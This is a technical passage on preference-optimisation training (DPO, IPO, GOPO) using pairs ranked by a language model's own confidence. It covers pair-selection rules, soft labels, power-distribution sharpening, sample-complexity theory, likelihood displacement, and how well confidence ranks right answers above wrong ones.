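| Adjacent ranks | N − 1 | +1, 0, 0, −1 |
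| Top with bottom, second with second-last, and so on | N/2, rounded down | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Top against every other | N − 1 | +3, −1, −1, −1 |
| All pairs | N(N − 1)/2 | +3, +1, −1, −3 |

At the first update, the policy equals the reference model, so every pair has the same weight and their gradients add up. Adjacent pairs then give an update in the same direction as a single pair of the top and bottom responses, because each middle response is chosen once and rejected once, and the two contributions cancel. Later updates differ because adjacent pairs also train the model to separate each response from its neighbour. Pairs drawn at random and labelled by confidence give, on average, an update in the same direction as using all pairs, but with more noise.

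Each response has its own confidence score, so forming all 28 pairs from a group of eight takes no more scoring than forming one. But the pairs all reuse the same eight scores, and one misplaced response affects seven of them. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that only 2/N of all pairs from a group of N include the best candidate, which is a quarter for a group of eight. Its method instead begins training with pairs that match the best candidate against each of the others. With confidence ranking, that rule relies heavily on the top response, which might be a confident mistake.

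Van Niekerk and colleagues write that higher-confidence responses in their dataset are preferred over lower-confidence ones, a description that fits any of these rules. Most direct comparisons of the rules use external labels.

*Finding the Sweet Spot* gives the most detailed comparison. Xiao and colleagues sampled between 5 and 200 responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.8 from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ranked the responses with a reward model, trained on pairs of the highest- and lowest-ranked responses, and tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions. Sampling more responses did not steadily improve the results, and two of the models tended to get worse.

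To find out why, they drew 200 responses per prompt and picked out seven: the highest and lowest scorers, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. For each model, they then trained a separate policy on each of the 21 possible pairings. Pairing the response two standard deviations above the mean with the one two below it usually worked best. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a length-adjusted win rate of 48.18%, about 3 points higher than the usual method of pairing the highest scorer with the lowest. Pairing the response two standard deviations above the mean with the one closest to one above gave only 34.63%. The highest-lowest pairs had the lowest training loss, which suggests that the two responses in each pair were easy to tell apart and that the model overfitted to these pairs.

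Xiao and colleagues use the best response in the whole group as the chosen one and the worst of five random responses as the rejected one. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for the response two standard deviations below the mean. The match is loose, because the lowest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, compared with about 2.7 for the lowest of 200. With 400 samples per prompt, the rule still gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct an adjusted win rate of 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for pairing the best response with the worst of the whole group.

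All of these rankings came from a reward model, so applying the result to confidence ranking is an inference. The part about the rejected response seems likely to apply, since the least confident of 200 responses may well be broken text. The advice to choose the best of as many samples as possible is less likely to apply. It works if a higher score still indicates a better response, and Xiao and colleagues say their method assumes a strong reward model. Under sequence log-probability, the top-ranked response in a very large group approaches the model's single most likely response, which may just be short.

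Other studies suggest avoiding the extremes. He, Zhang and colleagues got the best results when the two responses' grades differed by 2 or 3 points on their ten-point scale. Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, had people rank five replies in role-play conversations and trained reward models on pairs built in different ways. Training on adjacent pairs failed to converge reliably. Pairs that included the best or worst reply gave quick gains followed by oscillation, and using all pairs gave slower, steadier gains with a slight decline at the end. These results are for reward models rather than policies, but training on adjacent pairs should be at least as unreliable under confidence ranking, because neighbouring scores can be almost equal.

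*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with a rule that first picks the prompts on which the policy is most uncertain and then the pairs with the widest gap in the policy's implicit reward. The rule did not consistently improve win rate and took about 20 times as long per round as random selection. It did seem to prevent collapses in one weaker model, Gemma-2B. With one of the judges, that model's benchmark accuracy fell by 9.55 points on average with random pairs, varying widely between runs, but hardly changed with the selection rule.

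In that experiment an outside judge labelled every pair, so even a random pair added new information. Confidence ranking uses the policy both to select pairs and to label them. Simulations in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* suggest that relying on the policy for selection could hurt even when the labels are good. In those simulations, picking responses for comparison in proportion to their probability under the reference model did worse than picking pairs uniformly.

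### Hard labels, soft labels and ranks

A stored pair normally has a hard label, which records which response won but not by how much. The alternative is to store a target probability $p$ that the chosen response is better, and to train on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{soft}} = -\big[p \log \hat{p} + (1-p)\log(1-\hat{p})\big], \qquad \hat{p} = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

With $p = 1$ this is the DPO loss, which keeps widening the gap between the two responses because $\hat{p}$ never reaches 1. With $p = 0.75$, the gap stops widening when $\hat{p}$ reaches 0.75.

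In *Online Self-Preferring Language Models*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this loss with targets they got by asking the model itself which of two responses was better. In a test with the small model TinyLlama, the soft labels beat both DPO and IPO, a variant of DPO that stops at a fixed gap. Pairing the top response with the bottom one, the second with the second-last and so on was also more effective and stable than random pairing. This method is closer to confidence ranking than the reward-model studies are, but it used the model's comparison of two responses rather than the probability of each response.

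With confidence scores, the obvious target is $p = \sigma(s_w - s_l)$. When the score is sequence log-probability, this equals the chosen response's probability divided by the sum of the two probabilities. In the pens example, 0.24 against 0.08 gives a target of 0.75, and 0.24 against 0.02 gives 0.92. Real responses often differ much more. A gap of 10 in log-probability gives a target of 0.99995, which is effectively a hard label. Length-normalised scores can give targets that are too weak. The gap of 0.05 between A and B gives 0.51, which is close to no preference. A scaling factor could fix either problem, but choosing it well requires knowing how often a given gap corresponds to a real difference in quality, and the method has no labels for measuring this.

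Another option is to drop the magnitudes but still use the whole group. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, changed GRPO so that it uses only each response's rank. With $\rho_i = 1$ for the highest reward and $G$ responses in the group, the advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i^{\mathrm{rank}} = 2 - (\rho_i - 1)\,\frac{4}{G-1}$$

For the four responses about pens, the rank advantages are 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2, while GRPO's advantages are 1.44, 0.21, −0.31 and −1.34. The rank advantages are proportional to the all-pairs pushes of +3, +1, −1 and −3, so at the first update GOPO weights the four responses the same way as DPO on all pairs.

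Choi and colleagues argue that because reward models learn from comparisons, the order of their scores is more reliable than the size. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on groups of eight responses. GPT-5 compared outputs from the 8-billion-parameter models at matching training steps and preferred GOPO's to GRPO's 52% to 61% of the time for summaries and 46% to 59% for general chat. GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps on these tasks. Some of that speed may come from larger updates. By Choi and colleagues' formula, the expected squared size of the gradient's random part is 1.7 times as large for GOPO as for GRPO with groups of eight.

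These experiments also used reward models, and the argument about comparisons doesn't apply directly to confidence, because a language model's probabilities don't come from training on pairs. Ranks could still help with outliers. If seven responses have log-probabilities between −20 and −26 and the eighth is garbled text at −400, GRPO gives the seven almost the same advantage, about 0.38, and the garbled one −2.65. Ranks preserve the differences among the seven, which is useful if their order reflects quality and harmful if it is noise.

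Ranks also exaggerate tiny differences. Eight responses whose scores differ only in the third decimal place still get advantages from −2 to 2. GRPO has nearly the same problem because it divides by the standard deviation, which stretches evenly spaced scores to between about −1.5 and 1.5 even when the differences are tiny. A minimum gap like `delta` avoids this, as do versions of GRPO that skip the division.

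## What training on the pairs does to the policy

Training on confidence-ranked pairs is meant to sharpen the policy. How far this goes depends on what the labels record. If training uses the sizes of the log-probabilities, its end point is the original distribution raised to a power. If the labels record only the order of the responses, the DPO loss has no end point, and probability keeps shifting until training stops.

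### Log-probability as the reward

The exact solution of the KL-penalised goal behind DPO is $\pi_r$, the reference model reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give a short proof. Dividing the goal by $\beta$ and rearranging gives, for each prompt,

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi_r\big] + \log Z(x)$$

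The last term, the logarithm of the divisor in $\pi_r$, doesn't depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is $\pi_r$.

Now let the reward be the sequence log-probability under the frozen reference model, $r(x,y) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Then $\exp(r/\beta)$ is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1/\beta}$, and the solution becomes

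$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

Tomihari and Sato (2026) call this the power distribution in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*. Suppose a model can give only three responses to a prompt, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At $\beta = 1$ the exponent is 2. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing by their sum gives new probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. At $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting for DPO, the exponent is 11 and the top response has a probability of 0.996.

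The exponent is the same for every response only if the reward is the full sum of log-probabilities. With the length-normalised score, it becomes $1 + 1/(\beta |y|)$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 2 for a response of 10 tokens and 1.05 for one of 200, so training barely sharpens the distribution over long responses.

Raising the probabilities of whole responses to a power is different from lowering the temperature, which raises each token's probabilities to a power separately. Suppose the model begins its answer to the pens problem with "12" (on the way to 12 − 7) with probability 0.6, then splits evenly between three continuations, so each full response has probability 0.2. It begins with "3" (on the way to 3 × 12) with probability 0.4 and always continues the same way, so that response has probability 0.4. A temperature of 0.5 squares the first token's probabilities, which raises the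 probability of "12" to 0.69 after renormalising. Squaring the probabilities of full responses instead lowers it to 0.43, because the three responses at 0.2 shrink more than the one at 0.4. Tomihari and Sato prove the general result that, compared with temperature, the power distribution favours tokens after which the model's continuations are more concentrated.

None of this depends on which response is correct. Tomihari and Sato also derive how the average quality changes as the exponent $\alpha$ rises:

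$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\alpha}\big[r^*(x,y)\big] = \mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi_\alpha}\big(r^*(x,y),\, \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\alpha$ is the power distribution with exponent $\alpha$ and $r^*$ is the true quality. Sharpening helps on a prompt as long as better responses tend to have higher log-probabilities. In the three-response case, doubling the exponent raises accuracy from 50% to 66% if only the most probable response is correct, but lowers it from 30% to 24% if only the second most probable is correct.

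The covariance can also change sign as sharpening increases. Suppose a model gives one wrong response a probability of 0.40, the correct response 0.35, and 25 other wrong responses 0.01 each. At an exponent of 2, the correct response rises to 0.43 because sharpening nearly eliminates the 25 unlikely mistakes. At an exponent of 11, it falls to 0.19 because most of the probability has moved to the 0.40 mistake. An evaluation after a little sharpening would therefore show a gain that further sharpening would undo.

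Tomihari and Sato tested this on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, with the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model solved 50.8% of the problems with ordinary sampling and 71.4% with an approximate sampler for the power distribution with exponent 4. They then trained the model on power samples from 500 other problems, using supervised training instead of pairs, and it solved 64.3% with ordinary sampling. That is an improvement, but the untrained model solved 68.3% when sampled at a temperature of 0.25. The trained model solved the most, 72.2%, at that same temperature. As a control, they ran the power sampler on a network with random weights. The average log-probability per token rose from −13.4 to −12.4, but accuracy stayed at zero.

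### Labels that record only the order

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that if one response always beats another, the Bradley–Terry model implies an infinite reward gap between them, and DPO's optimal policy gives the losing response zero probability whatever the value of $\beta$. With human labels, this is partly a small-sample problem, because judges would usually disagree about a pair if enough of them compared it. A fixed scorer always orders the same two responses the same way, so confidence labels are deterministic and collecting more of them doesn't help.

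For one pair, $h = \Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)$ is the growth in the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one. The DPO loss $-\log \sigma(\beta h)$ keeps falling as $h$ grows, and its gradient's weight, $\sigma(-\beta h)$, shrinks slowly. At $\beta = 0.1$ the weight starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.1 only after the odds have grown by a factor of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. In practice, the learning rate and the number of updates determine where training ends.

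Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a toy policy over three actions. In one dataset, the first action beat the other two and the second beat the third, the same labels that a confidence ranking of three responses produces. After 18,000 updates, DPO had put all the probability on the first action at every penalty strength they tried.

Soft labels remove the problem because they put the minimum of the loss at a finite value of $h$. With the target $\sigma(s_w - s_l)$ and sequence log-probability as the score, the minimum is at $\beta h = s_w - s_l$, which gives the power distribution again. For the responses with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, the target is 0.625.

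Identity preference optimization, or IPO, is the solution that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose, and it needs only the order. Its reward is a win rate, $w(y)$, the chance that $y$ beats a response drawn from the distribution $\mu$ that supplies the pairs. Because a win rate lies between 0 and 1, the KL penalty, here with weight $\tau$, keeps its force. The optimum and the loss for one pair are

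$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\big(w(y)/\tau\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

The loss pulls $h$ towards a fixed target instead of letting it grow without limit. Suppose the pairs for the three-response model come from the model, and a tie counts as half a win. The top response ties with itself half the time and beats the other two, so its win rate is 0.25 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.75. The others have win rates of 0.35 and 0.10. At $\tau = 0.25$, the three weights $\exp(w/\tau)$ are about 20.1, 4.1 and 1.5. Multiplying them by the starting probabilities and normalising gives probabilities of about 0.87, 0.11 and 0.03.

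| End point of training | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Power rule, β = 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Power rule, β = 0.1 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| IPO, τ = 1 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| IPO, τ = 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| DPO on all pairs, any β | approaches 1 | approaches 0 | approaches 0 |

At $\tau = 0.25$ the target for every pair is $h = 2$, but the three pairs can't all meet it, because $h$ for the first response against the third is the sum of the other two values. At the optimum, $h$ is 1.6 for the first response against the second, 1.0 for the second against the third, and 2.6 for the first against the third. The pair that the model samples most often ends up closest to the target.

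The result therefore depends on how the responses are sampled. If a program drew the three responses equally often, the probabilities would end at 0.84, 0.13 and 0.02, with less separation between the top two. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove a general version of this for IPO. Under certain conditions on the preferences, sampling the higher-ranked responses more often widens the gap between two responses and makes the policy more concentrated. When confidence is measured by sequence log-probability, the same model initially does both the sampling and the ranking, so the highest-ranked responses are also the ones sampled most often.

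The two rules differ most when each response has a tiny probability, as realistic responses do. The win rate of such a response is the share of fresh samples that rank below it. IPO's optimum therefore multiplies the probability of even the likeliest response by at most $\frac{1}{\tau}/(1 - e^{-1/\tau})$, which is about 4 at $\tau = 0.25$ and 10 at $\tau = 0.1$, so a response that the model would write once in a billion attempts stays very rare. The power rule has no such limit. With an exponent of 11, it turns a log-probability gap of 10 between two responses into a gap of 110.

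Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive another formula for DPO's end point, which doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ describe how often each response appears as chosen and as rejected. The formula assumes that the two members of a pair are independent draws, so the same two responses can appear in either order. Confidence-ranked pairs break this assumption, which is why the formula can give finite odds where the actual loss has no minimum. The experiments by Pan and colleagues may apply better to these pairs. In them, improving the chosen responses consistently helped, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. If this holds for confidence ranking, a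 confident mistake at the top of the group would do more harm than a good response at the bottom.

### How many samples sharpening needs

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, provide the main theory of training on a model's own log-probabilities. They ask how many responses a program must sample and score before training reliably produces a sharpened model. Their version of DPO draws two responses, $y$ and $y'$, for each prompt and minimises the sum over all pairs of

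$$\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y' \mid x)} - \big[\log \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y' \mid x)\big]\Big)^2$$

The base model $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ is both the reference model and the scorer. The bracket at the end of the loss gives the direction and size of the change, so the loss doesn't need a chosen and a rejected response. For the responses at 0.5 and 0.3, the bracket is 0.51. At $\beta = 1$, training should therefore raise the odds of the first over the second from 1.7 to 2.8, in line with the power rule. The guarantee below applies to this regression loss, not to ordinary DPO on hard labels.

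Success means putting nearly all the probability on the base model's most likely response, $y^*(x)$. A trained model $\hat\pi$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-sharpened if

$$\Pr_x\big[\hat\pi(y^*(x) \mid x) \ge 1 - \delta\big] \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

In words, $y^*(x)$ has probability at least $1 - \delta$ on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts. In the three-response case with $\delta = 0.1$, the power rule achieves this when $\beta$ is below about 0.28.

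A program can't learn much about a response it never samples, so the theory needs a measure of how rare $y^*(x)$ is. Huang and colleagues call it the coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

If the top response has a probability of 0.5 on every prompt, the coefficient is 2. If it is 200 tokens long and each token has a probability of 0.9, the coefficient is about 1.4 billion. Requiring the exact top response is strict, since many wordings of a good answer would do. Huang and colleagues also prove versions of their results that count any response with close to the maximum probability as a success, and these need much less coverage.

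Their lower bound applies to any method that can only sample from the base model and compute probabilities. For some sets of possible models $\Pi$ with coverage coefficients of up to about $C$, every such method that gives $y^*(x)$ more than half the probability on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts needs a total number of samples of at least roughly

$$m \gtrsim \frac{C \log |\Pi|}{\epsilon^2\,\big(1 + \log(C/\epsilon)\big)}$$

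Halving the tolerated failure rate therefore takes nearly four times as many samples, and a top response that is one-tenth as likely takes almost ten times as many.

The DPO variant also needs a margin between the top response and every other response $y'$:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x) \ge (1 + \gamma)\, \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y' \mid x)$$

With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, $\gamma$ is about 0.67. When two responses are nearly tied, their rewards are almost equal, and the regression must be very precise to tell them apart. The need for such precision is partly an artefact of the definition, because "She has 29 pens left" and "Mia has 29 pens left" may be nearly tied even though the model has no need to separate them.

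Given this margin, a set $\Pi$ that contains the ideal policy and a $\beta$ no larger than about $\gamma\delta\epsilon$, the DPO variant produces an $(\epsilon, \delta)$-sharpened model with probability at least $1 - \rho$ from

$$m = \tilde{O}\left(\frac{C_{\mathrm{conc}}\, \log^3\!\big(C_{\mathrm{loss}}\, |\Pi| / \rho\big)}{\gamma^2 \delta^2 \epsilon^2}\right)$$

samples, where $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and smaller logarithmic factors. $C_{\mathrm{conc}}$ is a stricter version of coverage that must hold for every model in $\Pi$. $C_{\mathrm{loss}}$ is at least the number of possible responses. Huang and colleagues consider this last requirement mild because the number appears inside a logarithm. But for 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 the logarithm is about 2,300, and its cube is about 12 billion. The theorem is useful for showing how the difficulty scales, and it can't tell a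 developer how many pairs to collect.

Huang and colleagues also analyse supervised training on the most likely of $N$ samples, which needs no margin but needs many more responses per prompt. Another variant of DPO adds a bonus for exploring responses that the base model rarely writes. Its guarantee doesn't depend on coverage, and for some simple models it needs exponentially fewer samples. The usual way of building confidence-ranked pairs includes no such bonus.

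In the later paper *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the same loss and almost the same measure of coverage. They prove that for some problems, a single round of training on $n$ examples leaves the model without a majority response on at least a fraction of about $\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{cov}} \log|\Pi| / n}$ of prompts. This matches the scaling that Huang and colleagues found. Fu and colleagues add a guarantee for repeated rounds, but it assumes a minimum confidence on every prompt from the start, which limits how poor the first model can be.

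Both guarantees are about the model's most likely response. A model that gives high probability to the wrong answer, that Mia has 15 pens, could satisfy every condition and still be sharpened onto that answer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the most likely response is a useful one, and they tested this assumption separately by selecting likely responses from larger samples.

### No new information, but less searching

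Once the two responses and the scorer are known, a confidence label adds no information about quality. Let $L$ be the label, $Q$ the fact of which response is better, and $S$ the scorer with all its weights and settings. Anybody who has the prompt, the responses and the scorer can calculate $L$, so in the notation of information theory

$$I(L;\, Q \mid x, y_1, y_2, S) = 0$$

The policy starts out as a copy of the scorer, so it already has everything needed to produce a confidence label. Someone who couldn't see the scorer's probabilities might still learn something from that label. A human label can add information even for the policy, because the judge may know something that the scorer's weights don't contain.

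Training can still help because a model may contain information that it can't use quickly. Scoring a finished response takes one pass through the model, but finding the most likely response means searching an enormous number of strings. Huang and colleagues show that this search problem is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method solves it efficiently for every model. They describe self-improvement as a computational gain, in which the model searches and scores during training so that it can later produce high-likelihood responses directly.

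The pens example with two openings illustrates the gain. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step, starts with "12" because that opening has probability 0.6. It therefore misses the most likely full response, which starts with "3" and has probability 0.4. A program that samples a few responses and scores them would soon find it. With the power rule at $\beta = 1$, training raises that response's probability to 0.57. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds a response with probability above one half, so a single greedy attempt finds this one after training.

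The ranking is what gives training its direction. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) points out that training a model on exact samples from itself, without any selection, has an expected gradient of zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = 0$$

By the same reasoning, pairs labelled by a coin flip would not push the policy in any consistent direction at the first DPO update. But real self-training often sharpens the policy without any ranking. In the paper's experiments, a standard loop that truncated sampling at top-p 0.95 and went through the data twice per round steadily lowered the model's entropy. Exact sampling with a single pass kept entropy flat, though some of the evidence comes from a single run. An experiment on confidence-ranked pairs would need a control like this to separate the effect of the labels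 from that of the sampling settings.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that several methods for improving models without labels search for a set of behaviours across contexts that is as compressible and jointly predictable as possible. They prove that this kind of search, guided by a pretrained model, optimises a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. The search could correct an answer that looks likely on its own but conflicts with a rule that explains many other answers. Confidence ranking compares responses to one prompt at a time and doesn't explicitly check for consistency across prompts, so this theory gives it little direct support.

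### When both responses become less likely

The theory so far describes a policy that reaches its optimum, but actual DPO training can lower the probability of both responses in a pair, an effect known as likelihood displacement. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) traces this effect to the loss, which depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities and so can fall towards its minimum just because the rejected response's probability approaches zero.

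In the pens example, the chosen response starts with a probability of 0.24 and the rejected one with 0.02. Suppose training lowers them to 0.12 and 0.001. The ratio rises from 12 to 120, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.585, even though the model now writes the correct worked answer half as often. The total probability of the pair has dropped by 0.139, which has moved to other responses.

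DPO can change the probability of responses that never appear in the data. Probabilities add up to 1, so when the responses in the data lose probability, some of the others must gain it. Cho and colleagues report such a shift in their experiments. Pan and colleagues state a theorem that DPO leaves the probability of responses outside the data unchanged, but this can't hold generally.

IPO doesn't solve this problem. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO also controls only the ratio, so its optimal policy is usually not unique. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses, where the third never appears in the pairs. Any split of probability between the third response and the other two is then equally good, as long as the ratio of the first two is right. Language models also have responses that never appear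 in the pairs, because they can produce far more responses than any dataset can cover.

Whether the chosen response rises or falls depends on how much the two responses share. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of their log-probabilities with respect to the model's weights. To a first approximation, one small DPO update changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to

$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$$

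If the responses have nothing in common, the second term is near zero and the probability of the chosen response rises. If they are nearly identical, the two terms almost cancel, and a somewhat larger gradient for the rejected response can make the result negative, which lowers the probability of the chosen response.

A pair that differs in a single number shows how this can happen. Both responses begin "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 7 =", then the chosen one has 29 and the rejected one has 31, and both continue with the same words. The tokens before the number have the same context in both responses, so they cancel exactly in the loss. The update raises 29 and lowers 31, as intended, but it can also make the words after the number less likely. Suppose one of these words has a probability of 0.95 after the 29 and 0.80 after the 31, and the model adjusts it through a single logit shared by both contexts.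 The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 minus its probability. The chosen response therefore pushes the logit up by 0.05 and the rejected response pushes it down by 0.20, so the word becomes less likely in both.

In this toy model, with probabilities of 0.92 for 29 and 0.08 for 31, the gain at the number outweighs the losses only if fewer than about 22 such words follow. A real network can partly distinguish the contexts, so the effect may be weaker. But confidence ranking makes the conditions for it more common, because it selects the rejected response for its less probable tokens, which produce larger pushes. Near-identical pairs may therefore do harm as well as waste training time, which is another reason to filter them out.

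One common remedy adds a term with weight $\alpha$, $-\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, to directly raise the probability of the chosen response. Cho and colleagues calculate that with typical settings of $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, this term pushes that probability up at least ten times as hard as the DPO loss does. Training then becomes mostly supervised learning on the responses the model was most confident in. Another remedy, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty when the chosen response's probability falls below its value under the reference model, but Cho and colleagues show that a policy can still minimize the loss by driving the rejected response's probability to zero.

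Cho and colleagues propose replacing the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture, $\lambda \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1 - \lambda)\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. The mixture can't reach zero, so making the rejected response less likely eventually does little to lower the loss. For a single pair, they prove that the chosen response's probability never drops below $1 - \lambda$ times its starting value as long as every update lowers the loss. They also prove that the loss is lowest when the chosen response has a probability of exactly 1. If the chosen response is a confident mistake, such as the answer of 15 pens, a model at that minimum would always give the wrong answer.

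## How well the confidence ranking tracks quality

DPO moves the policy towards whichever response the ranking puts on top, so the method is only as good as the ranking. The natural measure is pair accuracy. Among pairs of responses to one prompt that really differ in quality, it is the share in which the better response has the higher score. For questions with right and wrong answers,

$$\text{pair accuracy} = \frac{\sum_x \big|\{(y^+, y^-) : s(y^+) > s(y^-)\}\big|}{\sum_x n_x^+\, n_x^-}$$

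Here $y^+$ is a right response to prompt $x$, $y^-$ is a wrong one, $s$ is the confidence score, and $n_x^+$ and $n_x^-$ are the numbers of right and wrong responses. A random ranking scores 50% on average. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) uses the same measure and calls it within-question discrimination. The measure gives the most weight to questions that the model gets right about half the time. With 30 responses, an even split contributes 225 pairs, a split of 29 to 1 contributes 29, and a question with only wrong responses contributes none.

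### Pair accuracy and calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right across many prompts, so that answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Calibration is the usual test of a model's confidence, but it is a poor measure of how well that confidence ranks answers to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues give the example of a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. Whatever it answers, its confidence is 0.95 on the easy questions and 0.05 on the hard ones. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to rank answers to the same question because they all tie.

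The ranking can even be backwards. Suppose a model answers one easy and one hard prompt ten times each:

| Prompt | Confidence | Right responses | Wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.8 | 4 | 1 |
| Easy | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Hard | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| Hard | 0.2 | 1 | 4 |

Four of the five responses at 0.8 confidence are right, as are five of the ten at 0.5 and one of the five at 0.2, so the calibration is again perfect. But confidence never ranks a right response above a wrong one for the same prompt. The one wrong response to the easy prompt ranks above or level with every right one, and the one right response to the hard prompt ranks below or level with every wrong one.

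A badly overconfident model can still rank its responses correctly. For example, a model that is right half the time, and gives its right answers a confidence of 0.99 and its wrong ones 0.98, ranks every right answer above every wrong one. Recalibrating the scores with any increasing function would not change the preference pairs.

Taubenfeld and colleagues compared both properties on nine instruction-tuned models and four reasoning benchmarks. Three of their four confidence scores come from asking the model about its own response. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the token that means "correct" when it rates the response. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after each score is rescaled to fit the data.

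| Score | Calibration error | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's rating, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% |
| Model's rating, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.090 | 59.0% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% |

The best-calibrated score ranks responses barely better than chance. The length-normalised probability has the worst calibration but the second-best pair accuracy. It still fails to rank the right response first in about 41% of pairs.

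That figure covers all pairs from 30 responses. Pairing only the top and bottom of a group should be more accurate because their scores lie further apart. If the scores of right and wrong responses follow two bell curves of equal width, 59% accuracy over all pairs corresponds to about 71% for the top and bottom of a group of eight. The real gain could be smaller because outliers, such as very short or repetitive responses, tend to get extreme scores.

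### One answer in many wordings

Sequence probability is the probability of one exact string, so responses giving an answer tend to score lower if the model can phrase that answer in many ways. Suppose the right answer has a total probability of 0.60, split evenly over 30 wordings, and a wrong answer has 0.40, split evenly over two. A random response is right 60% of the time, but each wrong wording has a probability of 0.20 and each right one only 0.02. Ranking by sequence probability therefore puts the wrong response first in every pair that has one of each.

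About 98% of groups of eight contain both answers, and in all of these the confidence ranking makes the wrong answer the chosen response and the right one the rejected response. Sharpening by the power rule with an exponent of only 2 cuts accuracy from 60% to 13%, because the right wordings get a total weight of 30 × 0.02² = 0.012 and the wrong ones get 2 × 0.20² = 0.08.

Dividing by length fixes this only if the right wordings are more than about 2.4 times as long as the wrong ones. Answer-span confidence is less affected because it leaves out the tokens used for phrasing, and so is majority voting, because it adds together the different wordings of each answer.

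Some evidence suggests that the total probability over an answer's different wordings is the informative quantity. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measures calibration over the meanings of answers, instead of their exact words, for models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets. Nearly all the base models, which have had no training beyond predicting text, were well calibrated when they answered directly, including the smallest ones. They were poorly calibrated in mathematics when they reasoned before answering.

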